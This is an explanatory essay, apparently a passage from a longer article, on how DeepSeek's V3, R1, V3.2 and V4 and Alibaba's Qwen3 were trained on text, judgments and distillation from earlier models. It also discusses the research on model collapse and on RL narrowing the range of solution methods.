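To measure what the expert data contributes, DeepSeek ran an ablation (an experiment that changes one ingredient and compares the results) on V2.5 rather than V3. It trained one version of the model on short worked answers and another on data from the experts.

| Test | Score, short answers | Score, expert data | Average length, short answers | Average length, expert data |
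|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 31.1 | 37.4 | 718 tokens | 783 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 769 tokens | 1,510 tokens |

On MATH-500, wrong answers fall by a third, from about 127 out of 500 to 84, but the responses become almost twice as long. In programming, the score rises by 6.3 points while the responses grow by only 9%, or 65 tokens. The extra length might explain much of the improvement in mathematics, but 65 tokens leave little room for rechecking, so in programming the expert data probably improved the solutions themselves.

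The experts also seem to have shortened the responses, as intended. The mathematical samples that DeepSeek later used to train R1 average about 6,100 tokens, four times the length of the V2.5 answers. The comparison is rough because the R1 figure comes from a different and probably harder set of problems.

The experiment is good evidence that the expert data was better for V2.5 than the short answers. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the internal R1, because the experts had also gone through RL and rejection sampling had filtered their answers. An expert that never saw an R1 answer might also have produced better data than the baseline's. To test this, DeepSeek would have needed a third version of V2.5, trained on data from experts that had learned only from the original answers before the same RL and filtering. A fourth version, trained directly on the internal R1's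 answers, would have shown how much using the experts reduced accuracy and shortened answers.

The numbers for V2.5 also don't carry over to V3. V3 has 671 billion parameters, compared with 236 billion for V2.5, and a stronger base model might gain less from the same data, or use it better. DeepSeek also says it chose the distillation settings for V3 to balance accuracy against length, so they may not be quite the same as those used for V2.5.

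DeepSeek says the method brings R1's "verification and reflection patterns" into V3, but the experiment measured accuracy and length, not how often a model checks its work. DeepSeek could have tested the claim directly by counting reflective words in the answers of the two versions of V2.5, as it did for R1-Zero.

### V3's own reinforcement learning

The released V3 also went through RL after SFT, so it did not acquire its reasoning habits from text alone. DeepSeek used GRPO on prompts from programming, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. It used rules to score mathematical answers that had a definite result, test cases to score code, and a reward model to score the rest.

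Measuring the effect of the experts' text without RL on V3's own weights would require testing the checkpoint saved after SFT, but DeepSeek published neither that checkpoint nor its scores. The checkpoint would still reflect the effects of RL on two other models, the internal R1 and the experts, which are the effects of interest here.

DeepSeek also trained V3's reward model from the SFT checkpoint, so the model that scored V3's answers had learned from the experts' writing. It might therefore have preferred answers that resembled theirs, though DeepSeek reports no test of this. Such a preference would mean that the experts influenced V3 through the scores as well as the training examples.

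The finished V3 was unusually good at mathematics for a chat model of its time. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On CNMO 2024, V3 scored 43.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1%, and GPT-4o 10.8%. DeepSeek credits the distillation from R1 for V3's lead in mathematics. That is plausible given the V2.5 experiment, but V3 also differs from those models in its pretraining and RL, so the lead doesn't show how much the distillation contributed.

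A better comparison is with Dev1, which started from the same base weights:

| Test | V3 | Dev1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 59.0 |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 58.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 57.5 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 94.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 71.7 |

V3 was trained on far more examples than Dev1 and also had RL, yet it trails by 15 to 21 points on the three harder tests. This is probably because DeepSeek wanted short answers from V3, and long working helps on hard competition problems. Dev1 may also have had the better teacher, since its traces came from R1-Zero and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how strong the internal R1 was. Still, V3's training procedure seems to have passed on a good part of a reasoning model's accuracy on ordinary problems but lost much of it on the hardest ones.

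### Versions form a chain, names form a circle

R1 taught V3 and V3 helped to train R1, but different versions of the models were involved. The table below lists the versions separately, and each depends only on models in the rows above it.

| Model | Starting weights | Other models whose text or judgments it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Earlier DeepSeek models | Not traced here |
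| Internal R1 | Not identified | Not identified |
| V3-Base | Random numbers | None that DeepSeek added deliberately |
| Domain experts | Not identified | Internal R1 |
| V3 | V3-Base | Domain experts; V2.5 |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | None |
| Dev1 and Dev2 | V3-Base | R1-Zero; V3 |
| Dev3 and the published R1 | V3-Base | Dev2; V3; V2.5, through data reused from V3 |

The order is only a partial timeline. R1-Zero needed only V3-Base, so DeepSeek could have trained it before V3 was finished. If the internal R1 started from V3-Base, the rows for those two models should change places. Neither change would make the lineage circular, since a model can only learn from text that already exists.

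The entry for V3-Base needs some support, because any training data from the internal R1 in V3-Base would have influenced every later model. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says this was unintentional. DeepSeek puts the model's knowledge cutoff at July 2024, four months before it let the public try any R1 model, so the web pages could hardly have included text from one.

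With that link ruled out, the internal R1 could have influenced the published R1 only through V3, and less than you might expect from their names. The published R1 learned to reason mainly from R1-Zero and its successors. R1-Zero had trained without any examples from V3, so it could have turned out the same even if the internal R1 had never existed.

The SFT data that DeepSeek reused from V3 also carried little from the internal R1 to the published R1. DeepSeek describes the reused part as non-reasoning data, and V2.5 had written the answers in V3's non-reasoning data. The experts' solutions were in the reasoning part. Some of the published R1's training examples therefore come from V2.5, an older chat model.

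The text and judgments that V3 produced for R1 could still have passed on habits that V3 had learned from the experts, most easily habits of presentation. DeepSeek ran no experiment to test this, such as having a chat model with no R1 ancestry rewrite R1-Zero's traces in V3's place.

### Which R1 taught V3?

The V3 report does not identify the internal R1 teacher beyond saying it belonged to the R1 series. The following is inferred from dates and dependencies.

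The published R1 is the easiest to exclude. Its first SFT stage used traces that V3 had rewritten, so Dev1 and everything after it came later than V3, or at least later than a working version of it. Of the models in R1's documented pipeline, only R1-Zero could have come before V3.

Going by the dates, R1-Zero could have been trained before or after V3's release. V3-Base's weights were public on December 25, 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that day in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that some people could apparently already use the new model through DeepSeek's chat site. R1 followed on January 20. DeepSeek reports about 198 hours of training for R1-Zero and 80 for R1, less than 12 days together. Daya Guo, one of the lead researchers, said R1 took two to three weeks to train, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Predicts Significant Progress in 2025* (2025). The whole pipeline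 could therefore have run in the 26 days after V3's weights appeared, though this doesn't prove that it did.

An earlier model, R1-Lite-Preview, is a stronger candidate. DeepSeek released it on its chat site, where users could see its reasoning, and claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* reproduces the announcement, dated November 20, 2024, five weeks before V3's weights appeared. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that R1-Lite-Preview's base model was smaller than V2.5. A later item, *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, adds that the published R1 had a different base model, so R1-Lite-Preview was not an early copy of it.

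DeepSeek also mentions a trial model with 30 billion parameters, whose promising results gave the company the confidence to train R1-Zero and R1 at full size. A model of that size would fit the description of R1-Lite-Preview, but DeepSeek doesn't say whether the two are related.

The teacher was most likely R1-Lite-Preview or an unreleased relative of it. R1-Lite-Preview carried the R1 name, was good at mathematics, and existed early enough to teach V3. DeepSeek's use of V2.5 for the ablation is weak evidence for this. If the expert data was ready while V3-Base was still in pretraining, V2.5 would have been the natural model to test it on, and the teacher could not have started from V3-Base. But DeepSeek may have chosen V2.5 because it took less compute to train.

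The word "internal" is weak evidence against the public preview, R1-Lite-Preview, and the complaints about format and length fit R1-Zero at least as well, so the teacher may have been an early R1-Zero run. In that case, V3 would have learned, through the experts, from a model that started from the same weights as V3, and would then have rewritten traces from that model or a close relative for Dev1. If the teacher was R1-Lite-Preview, it had a different base model and could influence V3 only through text.

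## DeepSeek after R1: the effect of repeated rounds

DeepSeek kept releasing general models after R1, and by the time it released V4 in April 2026, it could draw on more than a year of its own reasoning models. It usually discloses which weights a new model started from but is much less open about which earlier model wrote the training data.

| Model | Released | Starting weights | Models it learned from |
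|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | V3-Base | Not stated |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | V3-Base | Not stated |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | R1-0528 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | V3-Base, after more pretraining | Not stated |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | V3.1's base, after more pretraining | RL-trained specialists |
| V4 | April 2026 | Random numbers | More than ten RL-trained specialists |

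For rows marked "not stated" in the last column, the obvious guess is R1 or one of its successors, but DeepSeek could have trained new teachers that it never released.

### V3-0324 and R1-0528

DeepSeek's English release note for V3-0324 lists improvements in reasoning, coding and tool use but doesn't describe the starting weights or the training data. The Chinese blog 苏米客, which seems to be repeating DeepSeek's Chinese announcement, adds that the model has the same base as V3 and that DeepSeek used RL techniques from R1's training and matched the model's writing style to R1's. DeepSeek could have reused the techniques without using any of R1's text. The matching style is a better hint that R1 wrote some of the data, although a reward model that scored R1's style highly could have had the same effect.

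There is other evidence that V3-0324 was trained with RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) mentions a stabilising technique that DeepSeek has used in its RL pipeline since V3-0324. The gains over V3 were also large. V3-0324 scores 59.4% on AIME 2024, 20 points above V3 and level with Dev1, which wrote long traces. On GPQA it scores 68.4%, compared with the 59.1% reported for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

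R1-0528's documentation has a similar gap. ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, reports that R1-0528 has the same base as the first R1 and differs only in post-training. Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025) identifies that base as the V3-Base of December 2024 and says DeepSeek put more compute into post-training. The new model generates much longer reasoning, averaging 23,000 tokens per AIME 2025 problem, up from 12,000 for R1. Its score on that test rose from 70.0% to 87.5%. On SimpleQA, the test of factual recall, its score fell from 30.1% to 27.8%, according to the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card.

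"Same base" rules out a new pretraining run, but DeepSeek may have trained R1-0528 from either V3-Base, as it did R1, or the finished R1. If it started from V3-Base, R1-0528 could have inherited only R1's text or judgments. If it continued training R1, R1-0528 inherited R1's weights and the habits stored in them.

DeepSeek states that it post-trained Qwen3-8B-Base on reasoning traces from R1-0528. On AIME 2024, the resulting model beats Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own finished model from that base, by 10 points and matches Qwen3-235B, a model almost 30 times its size. This shows that R1-0528's traces were good training data, but they may not have been the model's only source of reasoning, because Qwen3-8B-Base's pretraining data may have included text from other reasoning models.

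### V3.1: one model for both styles

V3.1 can answer directly or write a reasoning trace first, depending on a marker in the prompt, so it replaced both V3-0324 and R1-0528. It roughly equals or beats R1-0528 when it reasons first and V3-0324 when it answers directly. On AIME 2024, it scores 93.1% with reasoning, against 91.4% for R1-0528, and 66.3% without reasoning, against 59.4% for V3-0324.

To learn both styles, V3.1 needed examples of both or rewards that produced them. The two older models were the obvious candidates for generating the examples, but DeepSeek doesn't name a source for the post-training data in its model card.

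According to the card, DeepSeek trained the original V3-Base on another 839 billion tokens, about 6% as many as in its original pretraining, so that it could handle longer texts. DeepSeek says it collected additional long documents for this. V3-Base's original data was almost certainly too old to contain R1's writing, but documents collected in 2025 could include some. DeepSeek doesn't say when the new documents date from or whether it removed AI-written text from them.

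DeepSeek says V3.1-Terminus, a September 2025 update, reduced the mixing of Chinese and English. The same mixing had been R1-Zero's most visible flaw, and there it came from RL on answers alone, with no teacher. V3.1's own RL could therefore have brought it back, so the mixing was not necessarily inherited from an earlier model.

### V3.2: specialists write for a general model

V3.2 continues the same line of base weights. DeepSeek trained the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus on 944 billion more tokens to adapt it to a less compute-intensive form of attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. By then the base had been trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens beyond V3-Base's original 14.8 trillion.

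For post-training, DeepSeek first made a separate specialist for each kind of task: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks (in which a model uses tools over many steps), agentic coding, agentic search, writing and general questions. Each specialist started from the V3.2 base and went through large-scale RL in its own domain. The specialists then wrote the training data for one general model, with different models writing the long traces and the direct answers. Finally, the general model went through thousands of RL steps on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek combined these in one stage because training on them one after another tends to make a model forget the earlier ones.

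As with V3, specialist models generated data for a general model, but here DeepSeek identifies the specialists' starting weights. The description implies that the general model started from the same base and so shared an initialisation with all its teachers.

DeepSeek reports that models trained on the specialists' data performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and that the later RL effectively removed the difference. It gives no figures for either comparison. The closest published numbers are for R1, where Dev3 beat its main teacher on AIME but trailed it on factual recall. That comparison involved one teacher and one student, so it is weak evidence of how well a single model can hold the skills of eight or more specialists.

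One experiment does show that RL could still improve the general model after it was fine-tuned on the specialists' text, including text from a specialist in general agentic tasks. DeepSeek ran RL on the fine-tuned model using only artificial agentic tasks, without reasoning traces. Its scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use. An earlier version, V3.2-Exp, had received agentic RL only in search and coding, which had not improved its scores on the same tests.

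### Models that write the questions

V3.2 also depended on an earlier model for its training problems. DeepSeek trained it on about 85,000 agentic tasks and used models to write the prompts for 64% of them. For the search tasks, one agent explored an obscure topic and wrote a question with a reference answer. Other agents attempted the question, and another agent checked everything. DeepSeek kept a question only if this check found the reference answer correct and every attempt wrong. It kept general agentic tasks only if the model solved them at least once in 100 tries, since GRPO provides no training signal on a task the model always fails.

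DeepSeek says these agents ran on V3.2. The finished V3.2 cannot have written its own training problems, so the agents must have used an earlier checkpoint. The most likely one is V3.2-Exp, which came out in September 2025 and had the same architecture. Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, describes V3.2-Exp as a release meant to prepare outside software for V3.2.

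Whoever writes the problems influences what the successor practises, even if the successor never copies an answer. If the writer overlooks a topic, it won't come up in training.

### A habit that keeps returning

DeepSeek observes that V3.2 often verifies its work redundantly and produces overlong attempts, sometimes running out of context before it finishes. R1 had the same fault, as did the internal version of R1 used to train V3's experts. When DeepSeek asked 85 of its own developers and researchers about V4, they also mentioned occasional overthinking.

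The habit of rechecking may have passed from model to model in the training data. It may also have arisen anew each time, because all these models went through RL that rewarded correct final answers, and rechecking often helps models reach them. To distinguish these explanations, DeepSeek would have to train one generation without any text from earlier reasoning models. It has discouraged the habit with a length penalty in V3.2's RL. When it relaxed that penalty for the experimental V3.2-Speciale, the average answer on AIME 2025 grew from 16,000 to 23,000 tokens and the score rose from 93.1% to 96.0%, so some of the rechecking evidently helps.

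### V4: merging without a second round of rewards

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two new models, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion, pretrained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens respectively. Their weights don't derive from V3 or R1, so anything they inherited from those models must have come through data or judgments. DeepSeek built the corpus on V3's pretraining data and added agentic data during mid-training, but doesn't say which models, if any, wrote the added data. It also doesn't say who or what wrote the examples on which it first fine-tuned the specialists.

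The specialists again went through SFT and then RL with GRPO. What changed is the merging. Instead of having the specialists write a dataset and then running mixed RL, DeepSeek used on-policy distillation, with the general model as the student and the specialists as its teachers. Training minimises

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the general model, π_Eᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to that specialist. A cheaper version of the method looks only at the token that the student actually wrote. DeepSeek found this noisy and often unstable, so it compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them, at each position. The student thus also learns how likely the teacher considered words that neither of them wrote. Ordinary text carries much less information than this.

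If several specialists teach the student on the same prompt and their weights sum to 1, the best possible student is a normalised geometric mean of its teachers, proportional to π_E₁^w₁ · π_E₂^w₂ and so on. In this mean, methods that only one teacher uses often become rare. Suppose two equally weighted specialists use a method 30% and 0.01% of the time. A student trained on an equal mixture of their answers would use it 15% of the time, while the geometric mean gives 0.65%. DeepSeek probably avoids most of this loss. It says the student learns from whichever specialist suits the task, and it sorts the training samples by teacher, which suggests one teacher per prompt.

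DeepSeek says that this merging largely avoids the loss of performance common with mixed RL or with averaging the specialists' weights. Its description of the method gives no specialist scores to compare with the merged model's, so the size of the gap between them is unknown for V4, as it is for V3.2. Outside evidence suggests that a merged model can outperform one of its teachers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) used on-policy distillation to merge specialists in several kinds of image-and-text task. The merged model beat the specialist in embodied tasks (those concerning robots and physical surroundings) in its own domain, because other teachers were better at part of it.

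V4 is also DeepSeek's purest example of RL affecting a model indirectly, because distillation replaced the final RL stage. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the student started from a checkpoint that had already been through RL. If it didn't, DeepSeek never ran RL on the weights it released. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Flash by redoing only the post-training, keeping the same architecture and size. It can therefore repeat the later stages without another pretraining run.

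### Model collapse

A well-known result suggests that this kind of repetition should make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from the articles until the synthetic dataset was as large as the original. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the synthetic text alone, had that copy write the next dataset, and so on. Nobody checked the text, and each dataset replaced the one before.

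Quality fell with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers call this model collapse. The model first loses rare content, and later its output barely resembles the original data.

One reason rare methods can disappear over repeated rounds is that each dataset is a finite sample. If one answer in 1,000 uses an unusual method, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A model trained on that sample is not taught the method, so the next dataset will probably lack it too. These errors accumulate because nothing in the loop restores what an earlier round lost. The models also fit their data imperfectly, which adds more errors.

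One reply is that developers don't usually throw the original data away. In a variant of their experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, and performance degraded only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the original data and added each new synthetic dataset to it. For linear regression, they proved that if new data replaces old, the error after n rounds is n times the first round's error, but if data accumulates, it is at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

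The other reply is to check the text. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained models on synthetic data for two tasks, computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news. Unfiltered data hurt performance, but selecting the better samples prevented the damage. The checker can make mistakes as long as it is good enough at telling better samples from worse ones.

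### Which safeguards DeepSeek has

DeepSeek has kept the original data, at least in pretraining. Apart from the small Qwen student, every model from V3-0324 to V3.2 is built on V3-Base, and V4's corpus extends V3's. DeepSeek also filters mass-produced and templated pages out of V4's web data, explicitly to reduce the risk of collapse. This filter should catch spam, but it could easily miss a careful solution copied from a chatbot.

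Restarting from base weights does not guarantee protection against collapse. Shumailov and colleagues also started each generation from the same pretrained model, and it still collapsed on the text they were fine-tuning it to write. For the post-training data, it matters more whether DeepSeek adds to its old examples or replaces them. DeepSeek reused part of V3's data for R1, but it doesn't say whether V3.2 or V4 kept any examples from earlier generations.

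Checking is strongest in mathematics and programming, where rules and test cases don't depend on a model's opinion. It is weaker elsewhere. For V3.2's general tasks, a model scores the answers against a written rubric. For V4, DeepSeek had the model being trained judge its own answers, and used RL to improve its judging and answering together. The main outside information then comes from rubrics and a small number of human annotations. If the model favors a certain kind of answer, the judge may well favor it too.

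*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found, in theory and in small experiments, that repeated training on verified data first improved a model, then moved it towards what the verifier treated as correct. With an imperfect verifier, the early gains could level off or reverse. Even a slight preference can have a large effect if it persists. Suppose that two methods are equally common and equally correct, but a judge keeps 60% of the answers that use one and 40% of those that use the other. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of methods in the filtered answers, the favored method accounts for 88% of answers after five rounds.

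DeepSeek checks answers only while training V4's specialists, not when merging them. During merging, the student copies its teachers' probabilities whether or not its own text is right. A bad habit in those probabilities is harder to remove than a bad trace in a dataset, which DeepSeek can simply delete.

DeepSeek did notice one accidental filter. Its scheduler sometimes interrupts a model mid-answer, and if the model then started over, long answers would be less likely to be finished than short ones. V4's system saves every token and resumes where the model stopped, so that interruptions don't bias training toward short answers.

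### Narrower solutions

Even perfect checking ensures only that solutions are correct, so a series of models could become steadily more accurate while losing all but one way to solve each kind of problem.

RL may narrow the range of methods a model uses. With a KL penalty against a fixed starting model, the optimal policy keeps correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the starting model. Without the penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that gives varied correct answers, so nothing in the objective corrects a drift towards one method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. During RL, DeepSeek also uses top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step to avoid training on very improbable ones. A method that begins with an excluded token can't be sampled, so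 it can't earn a reward.

Researchers often look for narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems has a pass@1 of 10%, but with 64 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve them all. If RL makes the model always solve six of the problems and never the other four, its pass@1 rises to 60% while its pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

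*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how Qwen and Llama models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RL. The RL versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both were given enough attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

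Distillation had the opposite effect in the same study. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the R1 data solved more problems than its base, even when both had many attempts. A likely reason is that a student can learn methods from a stronger teacher that it would never have found on its own. When the teacher and student start from the same base, as in V3.2, the student may have fewer new methods to learn.

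Longer RL can also widen the range of problems a model solves. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the smallest R1 student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for more than 2,000 RL steps on a broad mix of problems. They kept a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. The trained model solved some problems that the original student had failed on every attempt, mostly in areas where the student had been weak. On some mathematics tests where the student was already strong, pass@128 stayed flat or fell. Because the student had been distilled from an RL-trained model before this training, the experiment is closer to DeepSeek's practice than a single round of RL is, but its model is hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek's.

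V3-Base, R1 and R1-0528 are all public, and both R1 models were built on V3-Base. Outsiders could therefore compare the three models' pass@k curves and sort their correct solutions by method, which would show whether the second round of post-training reduced the variety of solutions that remained after the first. Pass@k alone is an imperfect measure of variety, because a model can solve every problem by the same method or reach a right answer by luck.

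## Qwen3: training data from QwQ-32B

DeepSeek often leaves out which earlier model wrote its training data. Alibaba's Qwen team names one for Qwen3, its 2025 family of eight open-weight models. The team fine-tuned the two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, on reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B, which it had earlier trained by RL. It then used the two flagships to teach the six smaller models. (The suffix A22B means that the model uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token.)

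### How Qwen trained QwQ-32B

Alibaba (2025) announced QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, in March 2025, about six weeks after R1. According to Qwen's brief account of the training, the team started RL from a cold-start checkpoint, as DeepSeek did with R1. The first stage covered only mathematics and code. A verifier checked final answers in mathematics, and a server ran the generated programs against test cases. Results in both subjects kept improving as this stage went on. A short second stage trained general abilities, such as following instructions and using tools, using scores from a reward model and some rules. These abilities improved without much loss in mathematics or code.

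QwQ-32B has about a twentieth of R1's parameters but nearly matches it in mathematics, scoring 79.5% on AIME 2024 against R1's 79.8%. It trails R1 by six points on GPQA.

Qwen doesn't say who or what wrote the data for QwQ-32B's own cold start, so outsiders can't trace the lineage further back. It is also unclear how much of QwQ-32B's reasoning ability came from RL, since Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that even meaningless rewards can raise Qwen2.5 models' scores.

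### Choosing the questions and answers

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how QwQ-32B's answers became cold-start data. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of test cases. It used an older chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove problems that were hard to check, such as those that had several parts or asked for general prose. It also removed every problem this model could answer correctly without step-by-step reasoning, because a student model might learn to guess from easy problems. The same model labelled each problem's subject so that the team could balance the mix.

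Qwen set some questions aside for validation and used QwQ-32B to generate N answers to each of the others. The Qwen3 report doesn't give N, which affects how hard the questions in the final set can be. If QwQ-32B solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 19% chance of producing at least one correct answer in four attempts and a 96% chance in 64. When QwQ-32B kept failing on a question, human annotators judged its answers, presumably to catch errors in the automatic check.

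For questions that QwQ-32B had solved at least once, Qwen removed answers that

- ended in a wrong result
- repeated themselves substantially
- were clearly guesses without adequate reasoning
- had a summary that contradicted the thinking
- mixed languages or changed style inappropriately
- looked suspiciously similar to a validation question.

This filtering is stricter than checking the final answer, because several of the filters also look at the reasoning. They should reject an answer that was right by luck, for example, but they would probably accept a trace that rechecks a correct step twice in different words or has a harmless verbal tic. Qwen doesn't mention rewriting the traces, so QwQ-32B's phrasing seems to have reached Qwen3 intact. DeepSeek, by contrast, had V3 reword R1-Zero's traces before training on them.

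Qwen trained on only a selected part of what remained, and it recommends using as few examples and training steps as possible at this stage. It wanted to teach the model basic patterns of reasoning without pushing for high scores right away, which it thought would leave more room for improvement during RL. This is plausible, since RL can reward only what the model samples, and a model that copied QwQ-32B very closely would rarely try anything QwQ-32B wouldn't. Yang and colleagues don't report the size of the set or any experiment with larger ones, so the claim rests on their experience.

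### Four stages and their authors

The two flagship models went through four stages of post-training, and each stage continued from the weights that the one before had produced.

| Stage | Training | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | SFT | QwQ-32B |
| 2. Reasoning RL | GRPO on 3,995 problems | The model in training |
| 3. Thinking mode fusion | SFT | The stage 2 checkpoint; not stated for answers without reasoning |
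| 4. General RL | RL on more than 20 kinds of task | The model in training |

For stage 2, Qwen chose problems that it had not used in the cold start, that covered many topics, and that were as hard as possible while still learnable for the cold-started model. QwQ-32B's text helped determine which problems the model could learn from, so it indirectly influenced what the model practised. Qwen also kept the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, steady or slowly rising, which should work against the narrowing that RL can cause.

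Over 170 steps of this RL, the larger flagship's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The starting score, from before any RL on the model's own weights, was well above the 59.0% that DeepSeek's Dev1 scored after its cold start. It isn't clear how much of that starting score was due to QwQ-32B's text, because Qwen gives no AIME score for the model before the cold start, and the base model had already trained on a great deal of mathematics.

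Stage 3 taught the model to answer either with a reasoning trace or directly, depending on a flag in the prompt. Fine-tuning a model on direct answers could damage its reasoning, so Qwen included reasoning traces too. To make them, Qwen had the stage 2 checkpoint answer the questions from the stage 1 cold start, kept the good answers by rejection sampling, and trained the same checkpoint on them. These answers replaced the ones QwQ-32B had written for stage 1, which the checkpoint had already learned from.

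DeepSeek used the same kind of data, traces from Dev2, to teach V3-Base a reasoning skill it lacked. Qwen's model already had the skill, and the data only had to preserve it.

In stage 4, Qwen scored answers with rules where it could. For other tasks, it either had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare the answers with a reference or used a reward model trained on human preferences. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had also screened the cold-start questions, but it didn't write any of the reasoning traces.

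Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. QwQ-32B has the same number of parameters, which makes it a convenient comparison:

| Test, with reasoning | QwQ-32B | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.5 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 62.7 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 65.6 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
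| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (preferred answers) | 89.5 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

After stage 2, Qwen3-32B was already better than its teacher, QwQ-32B, at mathematics, programming and science, but 11 points worse at following instructions. QwQ-32B had also been through general RL, but the cold start passed on little of what it learned there. The likely reason is that Qwen had asked it only questions with checkable answers, so the training data contained few examples of its other abilities. RL on reasoning problems may also have weakened Qwen3-32B's ability to follow instructions.

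The self-written traces in stage 3 didn't fully protect the model's reasoning. Its scores fell by about two points on AIME and one on LiveCodeBench in that stage, and a little more in stage 4. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model on hard problems, and accepted the loss to make it more versatile. The team reports no results for stage 3 without the traces, so it is unknown how much loss they prevented.

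### What Qwen2.5 contributed to pretraining

QwQ-32B's traces entered after pretraining, but other Qwen models had a hand in the pretraining data. Qwen pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and its older models supplied three kinds of text:

- **Extracted text.** Qwen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, to recognise the text in a large number of PDFs and similar documents.
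- **Rewritten text.** Qwen2.5 then refined the recognised text to improve its quality.
- **Synthetic text.** Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code snippets in dozens of domains.

Yang and colleagues report "trillions" of tokens of text from documents and trillions more of synthetic text. If each figure means at least two trillion, and the Qwen team used all of this text once, more than a tenth of the corpus had passed through an earlier Qwen model. The team also raised the share of synthetic and reasoning text in a later pretraining phase of about five trillion tokens, which other developers might call mid-training.

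A generator's tendencies could most easily have entered the Qwen3 base models through the synthetic text. A model that transcribes a document should add little except errors. A model that refines the transcript can change some of the wording, and a model that writes a worked solution from scratch determines both the wording and the method.

Those habits would count as an effect of RL only if the model that generated the text had been through RL, and the Qwen3 report doesn't establish that any of the generators had. It names them by family without saying whether Qwen used base or fully trained versions, or how it had trained them, and it doesn't list QwQ-32B among the models that wrote pretraining text. The Qwen3 base models may therefore show an effect of RL, but the report doesn't document one.

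The base models are strong at mathematics. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Base scores 71.8% on MATH, nine points more than DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is almost three times its size. Synthetic mathematics data may have helped, but Qwen published no comparison with a model trained without it.

### Teaching the smaller models

Qwen trained the six smaller models with what it calls strong-to-weak distillation instead of the four stages. This method starts with ordinary fine-tuning on teacher models' stored answers, some with reasoning and some without. The fine-tuning gave the smaller models basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch between the two styles.

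The six student models then went through on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher, so they could also learn from their own mistakes. Qwen describes no RL stage for the students. Based on that description, their reasoning comes from RL on the two teachers and, before that, on QwQ-32B.

| Model, with reasoning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
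| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7 | 27.9 | 12.3 |
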